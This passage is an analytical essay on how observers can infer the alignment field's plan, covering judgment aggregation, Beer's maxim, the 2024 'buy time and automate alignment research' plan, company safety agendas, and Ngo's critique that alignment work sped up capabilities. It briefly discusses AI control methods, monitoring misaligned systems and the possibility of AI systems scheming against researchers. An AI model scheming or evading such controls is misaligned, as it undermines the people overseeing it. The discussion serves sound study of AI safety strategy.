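The calculation assumes that the two observations are conditionally independent, meaning that within each explanation, the staff move makes the task specifications no more or less likely. This could easily be false. If funders who pay for experiments also ask for task specifications, the specifications might have a 50% chance under the funding explanation too. The probabilities would then be about 42%, 8% and 49%, and funding would be the most likely explanation. The observer should find out what the grant required before drawing conclusions from the specifications.

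The explanations can also be true together. A funder might reward experiments because it expects AI to do the later research, in which case the funder has the plan and the group is doing what gets funded. The observer should list that combination as a separate explanation, since Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations listed.

### A plan that few members hold

The example treats the group as having a single set of beliefs. When its members disagree, an observer who records the majority view on each question may describe a plan that most of them reject. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) analyses this problem, which legal scholars had already noticed in courts with several judges.

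Suppose three researchers consider a plan to delay powerful AI and use the extra time to have AI systems finish the alignment research. The plan works only if two things are true.

| Researcher | Time can be bought | AI can do the work in that time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each researcher's beliefs are consistent. Boris thinks governments could agree on a delay but doubts that AI systems can do the research. Carla disagrees with him on both points. A survey with a separate question for each belief would show two-thirds support for each, and an observer might report that the group relies on the plan, even though only Anna does.

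With a third requirement, even Anna may reject the plan. Suppose the plan also depends on companies using the results, and each researcher rejects a different one of the three requirements. Every requirement then has a two-to-one majority, but nobody accepts the plan. List and Pettit give an example with the same pattern, in which employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

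Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can turn every possible combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent set of group views. Groups avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions. For example, a company can let its directors settle the matter, which treats members unequally. A research field has no directors, so there is often no answer to what the field as a whole believes about the plan.

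The majority views do not conflict if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle then holds the majority view on every question, so at least that person accepts all of them. This might hold in alignment research if general optimism determined people's answers to every question. But people can be optimistic about governments and pessimistic about machines, as Boris is, or the reverse.

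An observer can estimate how serious the problem might be from the support for each step. If 80% of researchers accept each of four steps, the share who accept all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If 75% or fewer accept each step, it could be that no one accepts all four. The simple remedy is to ask each researcher about the whole plan and count those who accept all of it.

A group can also acquire an inconsistent plan over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must vote on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently choose. Researchers, funders and companies likewise make choices in different years, and nobody is responsible for checking that the choices fit together.

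### Beer's maxim

If members' beliefs are so hard to combine, an observer might instead judge the group by its results. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, had a maxim for this, that the purpose of a system is what it does. *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* (Harish, 2022) quotes Beer as saying that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions" and from the resulting state. Beer saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it consistently fails to do.

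Beer thought that observers supply a system's purpose, and he did not necessarily mean that anyone intends the results. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he complained that he lived forty miles from a main-line station, and concluded that the railway network's purpose was to discourage him from travelling by train. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, but used them to support this view. Other people, though, often use the maxim to accuse somebody of having a hidden motive.

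Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised the maxim in 2025. He argued that by its logic, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, when the hospital is trying to cure as many as it can and often fails because cancer is hard to cure. The purpose of New York's buses would likewise be to emit carbon dioxide, which is a side effect. Mindermann and Armstrong make a similar point, that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal doesn't necessarily want to fail.

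Alexander's best argument in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, his reply to readers, is about prediction. Suppose someone offers the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients. If its purpose is to cure as many as possible, it will probably accept. Now suppose the cure rate is about to rise to 70%, and someone proposes to keep it at 66% by getting a good doctor to start drinking again. If the hospital's purpose were to cure 66%, it should be interested. It would obviously refuse, so the 66% is a result of its work, not its purpose.

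He also shows how little an observer can learn from an action without context. President Biden's ban on exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China might have been meant to slow Chinese AI, but the ban alone fits equally well with a wish to protect Chinese buyers from bad chips or to keep young people in China from playing video games. Alexander lists seven such motives. People can confidently dismiss some of them because they know what Biden said, who lobbied him and what policymakers were discussing at the time. Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that an observer needs this kind of outside information.

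Aashish Reddy gives the most careful defence of the maxim in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. He agrees that it fails when a system is struggling with a hard problem, but thinks it works when the system's own structure produces the result, so that a different structure would produce a different one. If a civil service says it wants rapid change but rewards caution and slowness, its rewards are a better guide to what will happen.

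Reddy also distinguishes goals, which belong to individuals, from purposes, which belong to systems. A founder, a manager and a clerk may have different goals, and he asks whether the system's purpose is supposed to be an average that none of them holds. List and Pettit's examples justify this worry. Reddy's solution is to infer purpose from what a system is set up to do, as one can with a bird's wings, which are for flying although nobody designed them. But a wing has no plan, and an observer can use a system's purpose, in Reddy's sense, to predict its results well without learning what anyone involved is trying to achieve.

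Suppose twenty years of alignment research had produced much better AI products but no way to control very powerful systems. Beer's maxim would make better products the purpose of the field. Alexander would ask whether controlling powerful systems had proved too hard, and Reddy would ask whether researchers with different employers and grants would have got further. The results alone wouldn't answer either question. The same caution applies to Ngo's claim that the AI safety community tends to gain power.

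Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's readers, proposed a more direct test, which is to ask whether a system would happily switch if it could have the good result without the bad one. The hospital would. Alexander liked the test but pointed out that people within a system may give different answers. At a charity, the donors and most of the staff might gladly keep the good work and stop paying the chief executive, who would object. An observer of a research field should therefore put the question to researchers, funders and companies separately.

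Treating opposed groups as one system can be even more misleading. Alexander describes San Francisco, where some organisations build shelters for homeless people and others stop the police from forcing people into them. The two partly cancel each other out, so homelessness lasts longer. Someone who treated them as one system might conclude that its purpose was to preserve homelessness, although both are doing what they say they do.

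### Incentives and selection

Incentives can produce a consistent pattern of research without any shared plan, as when experiments are easier to publish than theory. In a stronger version of this argument, some readers told Alexander that an organisation set up to solve a problem tends to prolong it, or even make it worse, because it employs people who need the problem to continue. One of them called this Pournelle's Iron Law.

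Alexander replied that abolishing the fire department would not reduce the number of fires. This answers the strong version well, but it doesn't show that incentives are unimportant. A fire department may sincerely want fewer fires and still spend more on engines than on inspecting wiring, because it is easier to raise money for engines. Incentives probably affect which part of a problem people work on more often than they make people want the problem to last.

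Selection can produce the same pattern even if nobody responds to incentives. Suppose a field has 50 theory groups and 50 experimental groups. Each year a fifth of the remaining theory groups lose their funding and close, and new experimental groups replace them. After five years the field has shifted to about 16 theory groups and 84 experimental ones, although no researcher has changed their mind.

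An observer can check whether selection is responsible by tracking individual researchers. If existing researchers switched from theory to experiments, they may have been responding to a plan or to incentives. If they kept working on theory while newcomers did experiments, selection is the better explanation.

### Evidence that separates a plan from its rivals

A choice is most informative when the plan and the incentives favour different actions. Suppose the group in the earlier example turns down a large grant for other experiments because the work would leave no time to specify research tasks for AI systems. Groups seldom refuse money, so the observer might put the chance of this at only 30% if the group expects AI to do the later research, 10% if it expects today's methods to scale, and 2% if it is following the funding. The refusal is unlikely under all three explanations, but it is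 fifteen times as likely under the first as under the last, so updating the earlier figures of 70%, 14% and 16% gives about 92%, 6% and 1%.

Conflicts between a group's plan and its funding are rare because people with a plan look for funders who share it. Refusals seldom appear in public records, so an observer usually has to ask about them, and the answers may be unreliable because people enjoy telling stories about money they turned down. It helps to check whether the group had another grant waiting, since refusing money in favor of an equally generous grant reveals very little about its plan.

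How people react when an assumption fails can help show whether they are following a plan and, if so, which one. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An observer can rarely change how a research group's actions affect the world, but new results sometimes do, or at least change what the group believes about those effects.

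Suppose a careful study finds that AI systems make errors in alignment research that human experts cannot detect. A group that was counting on AI to do the later research should respond quickly, perhaps by looking for better ways to check the work or hiring people to do it instead. A group that expects today's methods to scale has less reason to change, unless its methods also depend on people catching such errors. A group that follows the funding can wait to see what its funders do.

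Timing matters because the funders will read the study too. If they respond by paying for better checks, all three groups may be working on them a year later, and an observer who looks only then will see no difference between the groups. The observer needs to know what each group did in the months before the funding changed, when a group still had to pay for any change of direction itself.

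## What observers say the alignment field's plan has been

Arb Research published annual reviews of technical AI safety from 2023 to 2025. The first was mostly an index of research agendas, but its editorial described the plan the field seemed to be following. According to the editorial, the big AI companies appeared to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight of work that people cannot easily check. The wider field was uncoordinated, but its "de facto agenda" was to throw together a dozen techniques that work on systems short of human-level AI and hope for the best.

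Some of the dozen were already in use, such as training models on human ratings. Others limit what a system can do, for instance by narrowing its purpose or running it in a sealed environment. Another is automated alignment research, though the review describes the expected work as only "passable". The description, which ends with "Who knows," also includes slowing AI development by spreading a safety culture, though according to the review this would be easy to game and slow to react.

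Combining weak techniques can be a sound idea. If five independent safeguards each catch 70% of dangerous failures, only about 0.2% get past all five. But if there is also a 10% chance that an event defeats every safeguard at once, the overall chance of failure is about 10%, and a sixth safeguard of the same kind would barely change it. According to the review, the companies' bet relied on capability not making a huge jump and on training not failing irreversibly to carry over to new situations. Either event might defeat many of the techniques at once.

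One of the review's names for the agenda was "Shlegeris v1", presumably after the researcher whose 2023 talk recommended something similar. If so, the review's description is partly based on that recommendation, and the two shouldn't count as independent evidence of what the field was doing. The review also left out governance work, secret work, and most work by company staff and academics who don't call it alignment. Its main author guessed that it was a couple of months out of date and contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

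The review was more careful about the everyday work of adjusting models after their main training. It listed "imputed assumptions", such as that progress will be fairly smooth, that AI systems will learn roughly human concepts, and that a system will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. It added that none of the companies or people named had been seen to state this theory. The 2025 edition calls nearly the same list the "general theory of change" for such work and omits that caveat. Someone who read only that edition could easily think the researchers had supplied the list themselves.

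### Six accounts side by side

Kovařík described his own plan in January 2024. In April 2026, *Have we already lost?* gave the fullest account of the community's plan, describing "the plan" as its author had understood it two years earlier.

Three other accounts are less detailed. The blogger Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* describes what the AI companies seem to intend. His *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarises Alexander's view of how people worried about AI have traditionally approached the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes what society as a whole is doing now.

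| Account | Whose plan, and when | Steps | Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 annual review | Technical safety researchers, 2023 | Combine many partial techniques, get some research help from AI, spread a safety culture | Public documents and private correspondence | No event that defeats most techniques at once |
| Kovařík | Himself and perhaps others, early 2024 | Hope for no sharp left turn, persuade people not to build the most dangerous AI, automate trusted processes, solve what remains | His own actions and beliefs | Trusted processes stay safe when automated |
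| *Have we already lost?* | The AI safety community, mid-2024 | Buy time, get research work from AI, turn it into solutions | A participant's memory and the community's investments | AI can help with the hard problems before it becomes too dangerous |
| Zvi on Alexander | People worried about AI, "traditional" | Support a global pause while preparing for there to be none | Alexander's essay, summarised by an opponent | Working for a pause doesn't ruin the preparations |
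| Zvi on the companies | AI companies, 2026 | Improve alignment and monitoring gradually, and hope | Public remarks, many by company staff | Gradual improvement keeps up with AI progress |
| 80,000 Hours | Society as a whole, 2026 | Let companies race and trust them to brake | Company conduct and written rules | A company will brake even if its rivals don't |

Much of the disagreement between these accounts arises because they describe different groups. A company can race while a safety researcher tries to buy time and society lets both continue. Kovařík's account and the 2024 plan are harder to reconcile. Kovařík looks for a kind of AI work that stays safe because people already trust the process. Under the 2024 plan, people would use a powerful system they don't fully trust, as long as they could control it well enough. Both involve automation, but a researcher could easily accept one and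 reject the other.

The two earliest accounts are also better evidence of what people thought at the time. *Have we already lost?* is a 2026 account of 2024, and its author already knew that much of the plan had gone badly. People tend to remember a plan as clearer than it was, especially when they are explaining how it failed.

In Zvi's summary, Alexander's view is that supporting a pause while preparing for a future without one is the "correct and traditional strategy". That phrase endorses the strategy as well as describing it. Zvi rejects Alexander's conclusion, so his summary is weak evidence of what people have traditionally done.

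### The plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* gives the plan three steps:

1. Buy time. The main approach was to get AI companies to promise to stop if their systems proved dangerous, along with proposals for "red lines" that developers shouldn't cross. A less popular alternative was to win the AI race by such a margin that the winner could spend many months of its lead on safety.
2. Develop powerful AI and get useful research work from it. The AI had to be strong enough to help but not too strong, and researchers had to find ways to align or control it. The methods could be makeshift, provided they worked on systems able to double or triple research productivity.
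3. Turn that work into technical and policy solutions during the time bought, so that the arrival of superintelligence goes well.

The promises in the first step are called responsible scaling policies. Under the original proposal, a company would test its systems, halt development if it found dangerous capabilities, and continue if the worries were overblown. This is less demanding than an immediate halt because the company can hope that the tests will find nothing.

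The effects of the first two steps multiply. Suppose the promises lead to a six-month pause and AI triples research productivity. The field would then get through about 18 months' worth of ordinary research. If the remaining problems would take unaided researchers ten years, that leaves eight and a half years of work undone. The plan can still succeed if the remaining problems are much smaller, if the pause is much longer, or if the first results make it safe to use stronger AI to speed up the research again. Many people seem to have been counting on something like the last of these, hoping, in the author's words, to "wing it" as AI got stronger.

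The author lists four key assumptions:

- Halting AI development is infeasible in the immediate future, but there might be enough political will for promises to pause once the situation becomes truly dangerous.
- The field has neither the time nor the ability to solve the alignment problem without help from AI.
- Researchers can get a lot of useful work from relatively weak AI systems, even with methods that won't carry over to much stronger ones.
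- Researchers can specify the technical problems well enough to give them to AI, even if AI only really works on tasks that are easy to specify or check.

The plan clearly depends on the last two, since without them there would be little useful work to collect. It would be good news if the second were false, because researchers could then solve the problem by themselves. The plan might still work, but they would have less reason to take its risks. The first contains two separate claims. If a halt became feasible, people could consider a better plan, but if companies wouldn't keep their promises, this plan would lose its main way of gaining time.

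The fourth assumption looks the most doubtful. Sequent is a non-profit launched in 2026 by researchers from the British AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Its founders are themselves betting on automated alignment research. They think it may be possible because coding agents are now good enough to run experiments and frontier models have begun to do research mathematics, as in the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

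But they also point out that researchers need judgement to choose which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that AI systems don't yet have as much of it as the best human researchers. Mistakes in work that relies on this judgement are very hard to catch. Sequent plans to check theory and experiments against each other, so that a false result has to pass two different tests. Its founders are still not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't scheming against them. If the founders are right, people may be able to give AI many well-defined tasks but still lack a good way to decide which tasks would solve the problem.

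*Have we already lost?* lists four kinds of investment that the plan suggested. The community invested heavily in Anthropic, where people could do technical research, pioneer the voluntary promises and gain a "seat at the table". It encouraged talented people to work on evaluations, meaning tests of what AI systems can and will do. Evaluations could persuade politicians that AI was dangerous, and companies needed them to know when their promises to pause applied. Other researchers developed alignment and control methods for current systems. Finally, researchers scoped out approaches that were not yet feasible, such as mechanistic interpretability, so that AI could do much of the work later.

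The author says that the community largely carried out this plan. The investments fit the plan, but most of them also have other explanations. Someone might join Anthropic for the salary or for access to its models, and companies also want evaluations for commercial reasons. The fourth investment could be more informative, because preparing a problem for future AI workers makes little sense unless one expects to have them. But interpretability attracted people for many other reasons. To support the author's claim, an observer would need to find researchers who chose a problem because AI could take it over later.

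McLean's interviews provide a partial check, since he finished them before anyone could know how the plan would turn out. He also asked people to answer from their own views rather than defer to others. Their support for safety tests, better supervision of AI and regulation is consistent with the first two steps, but it doesn't show that those who wanted tests saw them as a way to buy time for automated research.

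### Whose plan it was

One reader replied that this had been "the Constellation Plan" and not the plan of the whole AI safety field. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley, and the reader meant the group of people around it. The reader added that much of the work of Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, had been to make sure people could pursue other plans too.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* refers to "our original RSP blog post" (RSP stands for responsible scaling policy), so the author was probably among the people who proposed the promises on which the plan relied. This makes the account better evidence about that group, whose intentions the author could know directly. It is worse evidence about everyone else, because people who work together on a plan may not notice how many others never adopted it.

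In Mintzberg's terms, the plan could have been deliberate for the people around Constellation and emergent for the wider field. A student who joined an evaluations team in 2024 helped carry out the first step, even if no one had told them about the other two.

In the second part, the author also claims that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, whereas in 2024 it employed the largest share but less than half. The author says that the community doesn't really exist independently of the company. If so, asking about the field's plan would be nearly the same as asking about Anthropic's.

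One reader objected that the claim was an exaggeration because there are many safety organisations besides Anthropic. Another thought it false for governance, policy and public opinion, though "pretty plausible" for technical work. Anthropic's share depends heavily on whether non-technical staff are counted. McAleese estimates that there are about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. If Anthropic employed 60% of the technical staff (an invented figure) and none of the others, it would have 360 people, or about a third of the total. A headcount doesn't measure skill, and nobody in the exchange gave a way to measure it, so the author's claim is hard to test.

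Another argument began when a researcher criticised the AI safety community for concentrating on technical alignment while neglecting institutions and competition between companies. The researcher didn't want to rely on what people said, and claimed that large parts of the community, including most people working on scalable alignment, interpretability and deception, act as though solving the technical problem were enough.

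An alignment researcher replied that practically every technical alignment researcher they could think of talks about governance and races between companies, and named several prominent people and organisations that reject the belief. As evidence from actions rather than words, the researcher said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left technical alignment for governance. They added that other organisations were also putting money and people into policy, but admitted not knowing the proportions.

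The reply then identified a circular argument. If "the AI safety community" means people who work on technical alignment, its members work on technical alignment by definition, so their choice of work can't be evidence that the community neglects governance. The critic answered that the post was aimed mainly at the leading AI companies and their allies, who gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. That claim is more defensible because one can identify this group without first looking at its research topics.

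A third person explained why a job can be a poor guide to someone's beliefs. They worked on technical safety because they were better at it than at other things, but they agreed with much of the critic's view and gave almost all of their donations to AI governance. Their job fits the belief that technical work is enough, but their donations don't. Similarly, teams in a group can divide work without believing that their own part is sufficient. For example, one team might develop safer laboratory equipment while another campaigns for laws requiring laboratories to use it.

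The critic may still be right that the field spends too little on governance. Each researcher can have a sensible reason to do technical work while nobody checks whether enough people work on governance. To test the critic's claim, an observer would have to compare the money and staff devoted to each kind of work across the whole field, including the organisations the reply listed.

### What the companies say they will do

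An AI company has managers who could write down a plan, so an observer can ask for one. In 2022, shortly after OpenAI published its approach to alignment research, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publicly challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They summarised OpenAI's approach as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI" and disagreed with it, but strongly supported the decision to publish it.

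They argued that a written plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies. When new evidence undermines an assumption, the company can also see which later decisions need to change. The plan could have branches for different futures and leave out sensitive details. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had any plan, even a secret one.

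This was only an impression, and they hadn't shown the companies a draft. One reader thought they should have, since it would have been easy and might have corrected mistakes. The reader would have been very surprised if the companies had done little thinking about strategy, but less surprised if they had no agreed view or no document setting it out. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, but only a company that had done little thinking would have to start from scratch if someone demanded a plan.

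By 2025, the companies' positions had almost reversed. Arb Research lists a public alignment agenda for Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and several shorter documents for Anthropic, one of which it calls "an old vague view". For OpenAI, which had received the praise in 2022, it lists only the personal views of the researcher Boaz Barak, and it finds no named successor to the company's Superalignment team. This doesn't show that the challenge influenced Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and OpenAI may well have plans it doesn't publish.

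A published plan also needs people to carry it out. Arb Research's upper limits for the share of staff who work on safety range from 1% to 5% across five companies. These limits don't track how worried the companies' leaders say they are. Of the two companies whose leaders put the chance of "AI doom" at 20% or more, one has the highest limit and the other has the lowest.

The second company's leaders may believe its estimate but think that they can do little about the risk, or that hiring more safety staff wouldn't reduce it much. A headcount is also a poor measure of a plan that relies on AI to do the research. As the review notes, its percentages leave out "the AIs". An observer of such a plan would also want to know how much computing power the company reserves for safety research, and whether that amount increases when its systems become able to do more of the work.

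The companies show some signs of preparing for this. Google DeepMind has a team for automated alignment research, and Arb Research reports that most of the industry funds work on using existing models to improve and align later ones. The review also reports that leaders at three of the five companies have given dates for the full automation of AI research, ranging from mid-2027 to 2035. A company that expects AI to automate its capabilities research by then needs some account of what will happen to its alignment research at the same time.

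Outside ratings give a rougher comparison. Arb Research averages safety scores from three sources, including the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index. The five companies' averages range from 17% to 51%. A single score doesn't show whether a company has a plan, because good conduct in other areas can offset the lack of a plan.

Some observers think the companies have a plan but prefer not to say so. The policy analyst Dean Ball says there is a "silent consensus" that people should eventually hand control to AI systems. Jan Leike, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, denies this. Zvi discusses an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that top AI executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. He suspects that "top AI executives" mostly means OpenAI. If so, this description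 of Anthropic's plan comes from a competitor with an interest in making it sound alarming.

Barak also wants people to keep control. As Zvi describes it, Barak would use monitoring and aligned AI systems to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path would fail, and his alternative requires a cap on the rate of AI progress, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce. Zvi concludes that "The Plan is No Plan".

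Zvi's claim that the companies have no plan is probably too strong. Barak has described steps that would serve a goal, so he has at least part of a plan, though an essential part is missing. Zvi also believes that any way of building superintelligence will lead to a handover or something at least as bad, so few of the companies' proposals could satisfy him. His criticism is more persuasive as a judgement that their plans are inadequate.

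A company's stated plan can also include conditions for abandoning it. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The change makes OpenAI more candid about competition, but it also means that one company's promise to stop may depend on what the least careful company does.

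### What capabilities researchers believe

Kovařík suspected that capabilities researchers might be following the short version of his plan without knowing it. The companies' published agendas are weak evidence for this, because safety staff and executives write them, and an engineer who makes training runs more efficient may never have read one.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Zvi quotes, described a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people who build AI. She said some want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that organisations end up working to bring AI about sooner, whatever their original goal.

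If these remarks are typical, many capabilities researchers have something closer to what Mintzberg and Waters call an imposed strategy, in which outside forces leave little choice. They might take the risk seriously and have no view about how their work would lead to a good outcome. A researcher who hopes a government will step in still has one thing in common with Kovařík, who hopes somebody else will deal with the sharp left turn.

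But people who talk to journalists or post about the future of AI have usually thought about it more than their colleagues. A survey can correct for this if it reaches a representative sample, but it would need to ask more than how likely a catastrophe is. Two engineers might both say 10%, one because she expects alignment researchers to solve most of the problem and the other because he thinks the problem is small. Only the first is relying on anything like the field's plan. It would be better to ask what they expect to happen if alignment research fails, and whether they would then stop.

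### The last step

Two of the reconstructions find that the last step is the least developed. *Have we already lost?* argues that the least effort went into the last of the 2024 plan's three steps, turning AI's work into solutions. Kovařík joked that people might "wing it" when they reached the last step in his reconstruction.

The two accounts agree less than their shared phrase implies. Kovařík worries about what happens after people have safely automated most of the economy, while the 2024 plan ends before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. The accounts therefore don't confirm that the field has neglected a particular problem, but they do suggest that people in different parts of it have been willing to start on a plan without knowing how it ends.

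People often leave the details of ordinary plans for later, and the 2024 plan could reasonably leave its last step vague if the field would have enough time, and good enough AI help, to fill it in. But the first two steps were supposed to provide both. If the promises gave the field less time than people expected, the field would have to work out the last step in a hurry, with AI systems whose advice it could not fully check.

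The third part of *Have we already lost?* reports that makeshift alignment and control methods had kept working on more capable systems than some people expected. This is encouraging for the second step, because researchers can get work from such systems. But even if the earlier steps succeed, researchers would still need to know which research to ask for, how to tell whether it was right, and who would put the results into practice.

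Few of the investments in the 2024 plan addressed those questions. Evaluations mainly supported the first step, and control methods the second. Only the work on approaches that AI might later take over was clearly aimed at the third, and it dealt with technical problems, not policy. Sequent's launch is a sign that some people now consider the third step neglected. Its founders say that safety research inside the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical, and they want a wider range, with more theory. They have a reason to emphasise this gap, since they hope to raise $100 million to $150 million to fill it. They expect to have only 40 to 80 staff in two years, and any of their research bets could fail.

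## The 2026 dispute over the field's aims and its effects

Most accounts of the alignment field's plan take it for granted that researchers were trying to do what they said they were doing. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, no longer does. In *What just happened?* (2026), a series of essays, he judges the alignment community by its conduct over the past decade. His 2024 post had described the community's tendency to gain power without condemning it, but the series is openly an accusation. The argument has four steps:

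1. The community's stated aim was to advance alignment faster than capabilities.
2. Some of its leading members did a great deal to advance capabilities.
3. The reasons they gave shifted to fit whatever they were working on.
4. The stated aim was therefore not what guided the work.

Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He concludes that nobody should trust people with this tendency with great power, or trust a community that fails to hold them accountable. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but his conclusion doesn't depend on whether it was, because people whose stated reasons don't guide their actions are unreliable even when things turn out well.

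The conclusion requires the third step, because without it the same history would also fit people who pursued their aim honestly and failed. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, an objection that predates the series, makes a similar point about activist movements. It argues that ordinary failures explain most of the cases and that studying their particular causes is more useful.

### What the alignment researchers built

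Around 2018, alignment researchers had several theoretical proposals for scalable oversight. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher at OpenAI, hoped to combine many systems that safely imitate people into a more capable system that would also be safe. By Ngo's account, the engineering work instead focused on training from human feedback, which Christiano pursued with his colleagues Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, as did Jan Leike, then at DeepMind. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments, and later papers applied the method to language models. At OpenAI, this work led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done little of this work differently.

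The papers show what people built, but the evidence for why they built it comes partly from interviews and memory. Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* that Amodei told her in 2019 he wanted a language model capable enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo believes Amodei was also trying to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

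The evidence about WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet, depends even more on memory. Ngo recalls John Schulman, a senior OpenAI researcher, explaining that models able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A commenter who was then on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling the people involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad. The two recollections agree that people made this argument at the time.

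WebGPT matters because ChatGPT followed it. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training from human feedback. Ngo does not clearly remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch in terms of safety, but he assumes they thought somebody else would do it if they didn't.

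At DeepMind, the few people who took human-level AI seriously mostly expected it to come from agents in simulated worlds. That changed after Irving arrived from OpenAI, according to Ngo and Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained from human feedback, which his team presented as a way to better align such systems. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said of this work, "You needed RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] to build a real chatbot."

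Anthropic's first paper is better evidence of a stated aim, because the researchers wrote that they wanted to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and thought it was "time to tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that they were creating a new kind of system in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing assistant safer. That system became the predecessor of Claude. He credits Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, and admits that he doesn't know which of the researchers sincerely thought they were helping alignment more than capabilities.

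### Two corrections

Mallaby names Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling of GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he did not support it. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving supported it. Christiano's work on human feedback is therefore separate from the decision to build larger models, though both helped produce ChatGPT.

Ngo also withdrew his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the scaling-laws paper, in which OpenAI researchers showed that language models improve predictably as they grow. Commenters had replied that OpenAI withheld the paper for about six months and that, according to a well-placed source, Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo had no inside information and had inferred what Amodei wanted from Amodei's roles as team leader and senior author. The same correction weakens an earlier passage, which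 Ngo left in place, where he cites the paper's release as evidence that Amodei had no coherent plan.

### Arguments for going faster

Ngo's main evidence that the reasons shifted is a set of arguments about "overhangs". An overhang is an unused resource, such as spare computing power, that could cause abrupt progress once AI developers start using it. If abrupt progress is the main danger, it may be safer to use up the resource early. Christiano argued this way about investment in language-model agents. He also thought that avoiding human feedback would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush when they realized what it could do. Sam Altman applied the argument to faster progress in algorithms. Ngo stopped believing him when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power Altman had said was dangerous to accumulate.

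Each of these arguments assumes that something else will slow progress later. Ngo points out that if people use the argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, almost nothing is left to slow progress. The supply of chips was the best remaining candidate, but many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors without needing more hardware. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that people who do can no longer rely on hardware limits to slow progress.

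One commenter defended a more careful version, in which the aim is to slow progress at a given level of capability, whatever the date. Suppose, using invented dates, that AI would pass through the most dangerous range of capability between 2034 and 2035 without early work, and between 2028 and 2030 with it. The world would lose six years of preparation before the dangerous range and gain one extra year inside it. That would be a good exchange if a year of studying nearly dangerous systems is more useful than six earlier years, which is possible but needs an argument.

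The overhang arguments could have been sincere even if they were poor. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic who defends much of Christiano's work, also thinks they look bad or half-baked in retrospect. Ngo collects the arguments from several people, so one person didn't necessarily move from excuse to excuse, and he says he isn't accusing any individual of circular reasoning. His complaint is about the community, which counted Christiano's work as alignment research because it might lead to better oversight, then accepted Amodei's larger models because they might help with work like Christiano's. Each extra step in this chain of justification makes it easier to describe ordinary capabilities research as good for alignment.

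Ngo infers insincerity in one case, but the inference is weak. People at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to human-level AI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, yet alignment researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone can fear an agent that learns everything from rewards and still accept a modest amount of reward training for a model that has learned mostly by imitating text.

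Commenters also found that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a critic of the AI companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper on summarising text from human feedback. He liked that the researchers had measured how far they could push the method before it broke down. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and said it might move him a bit towards thinking the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

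### Whose aim it was

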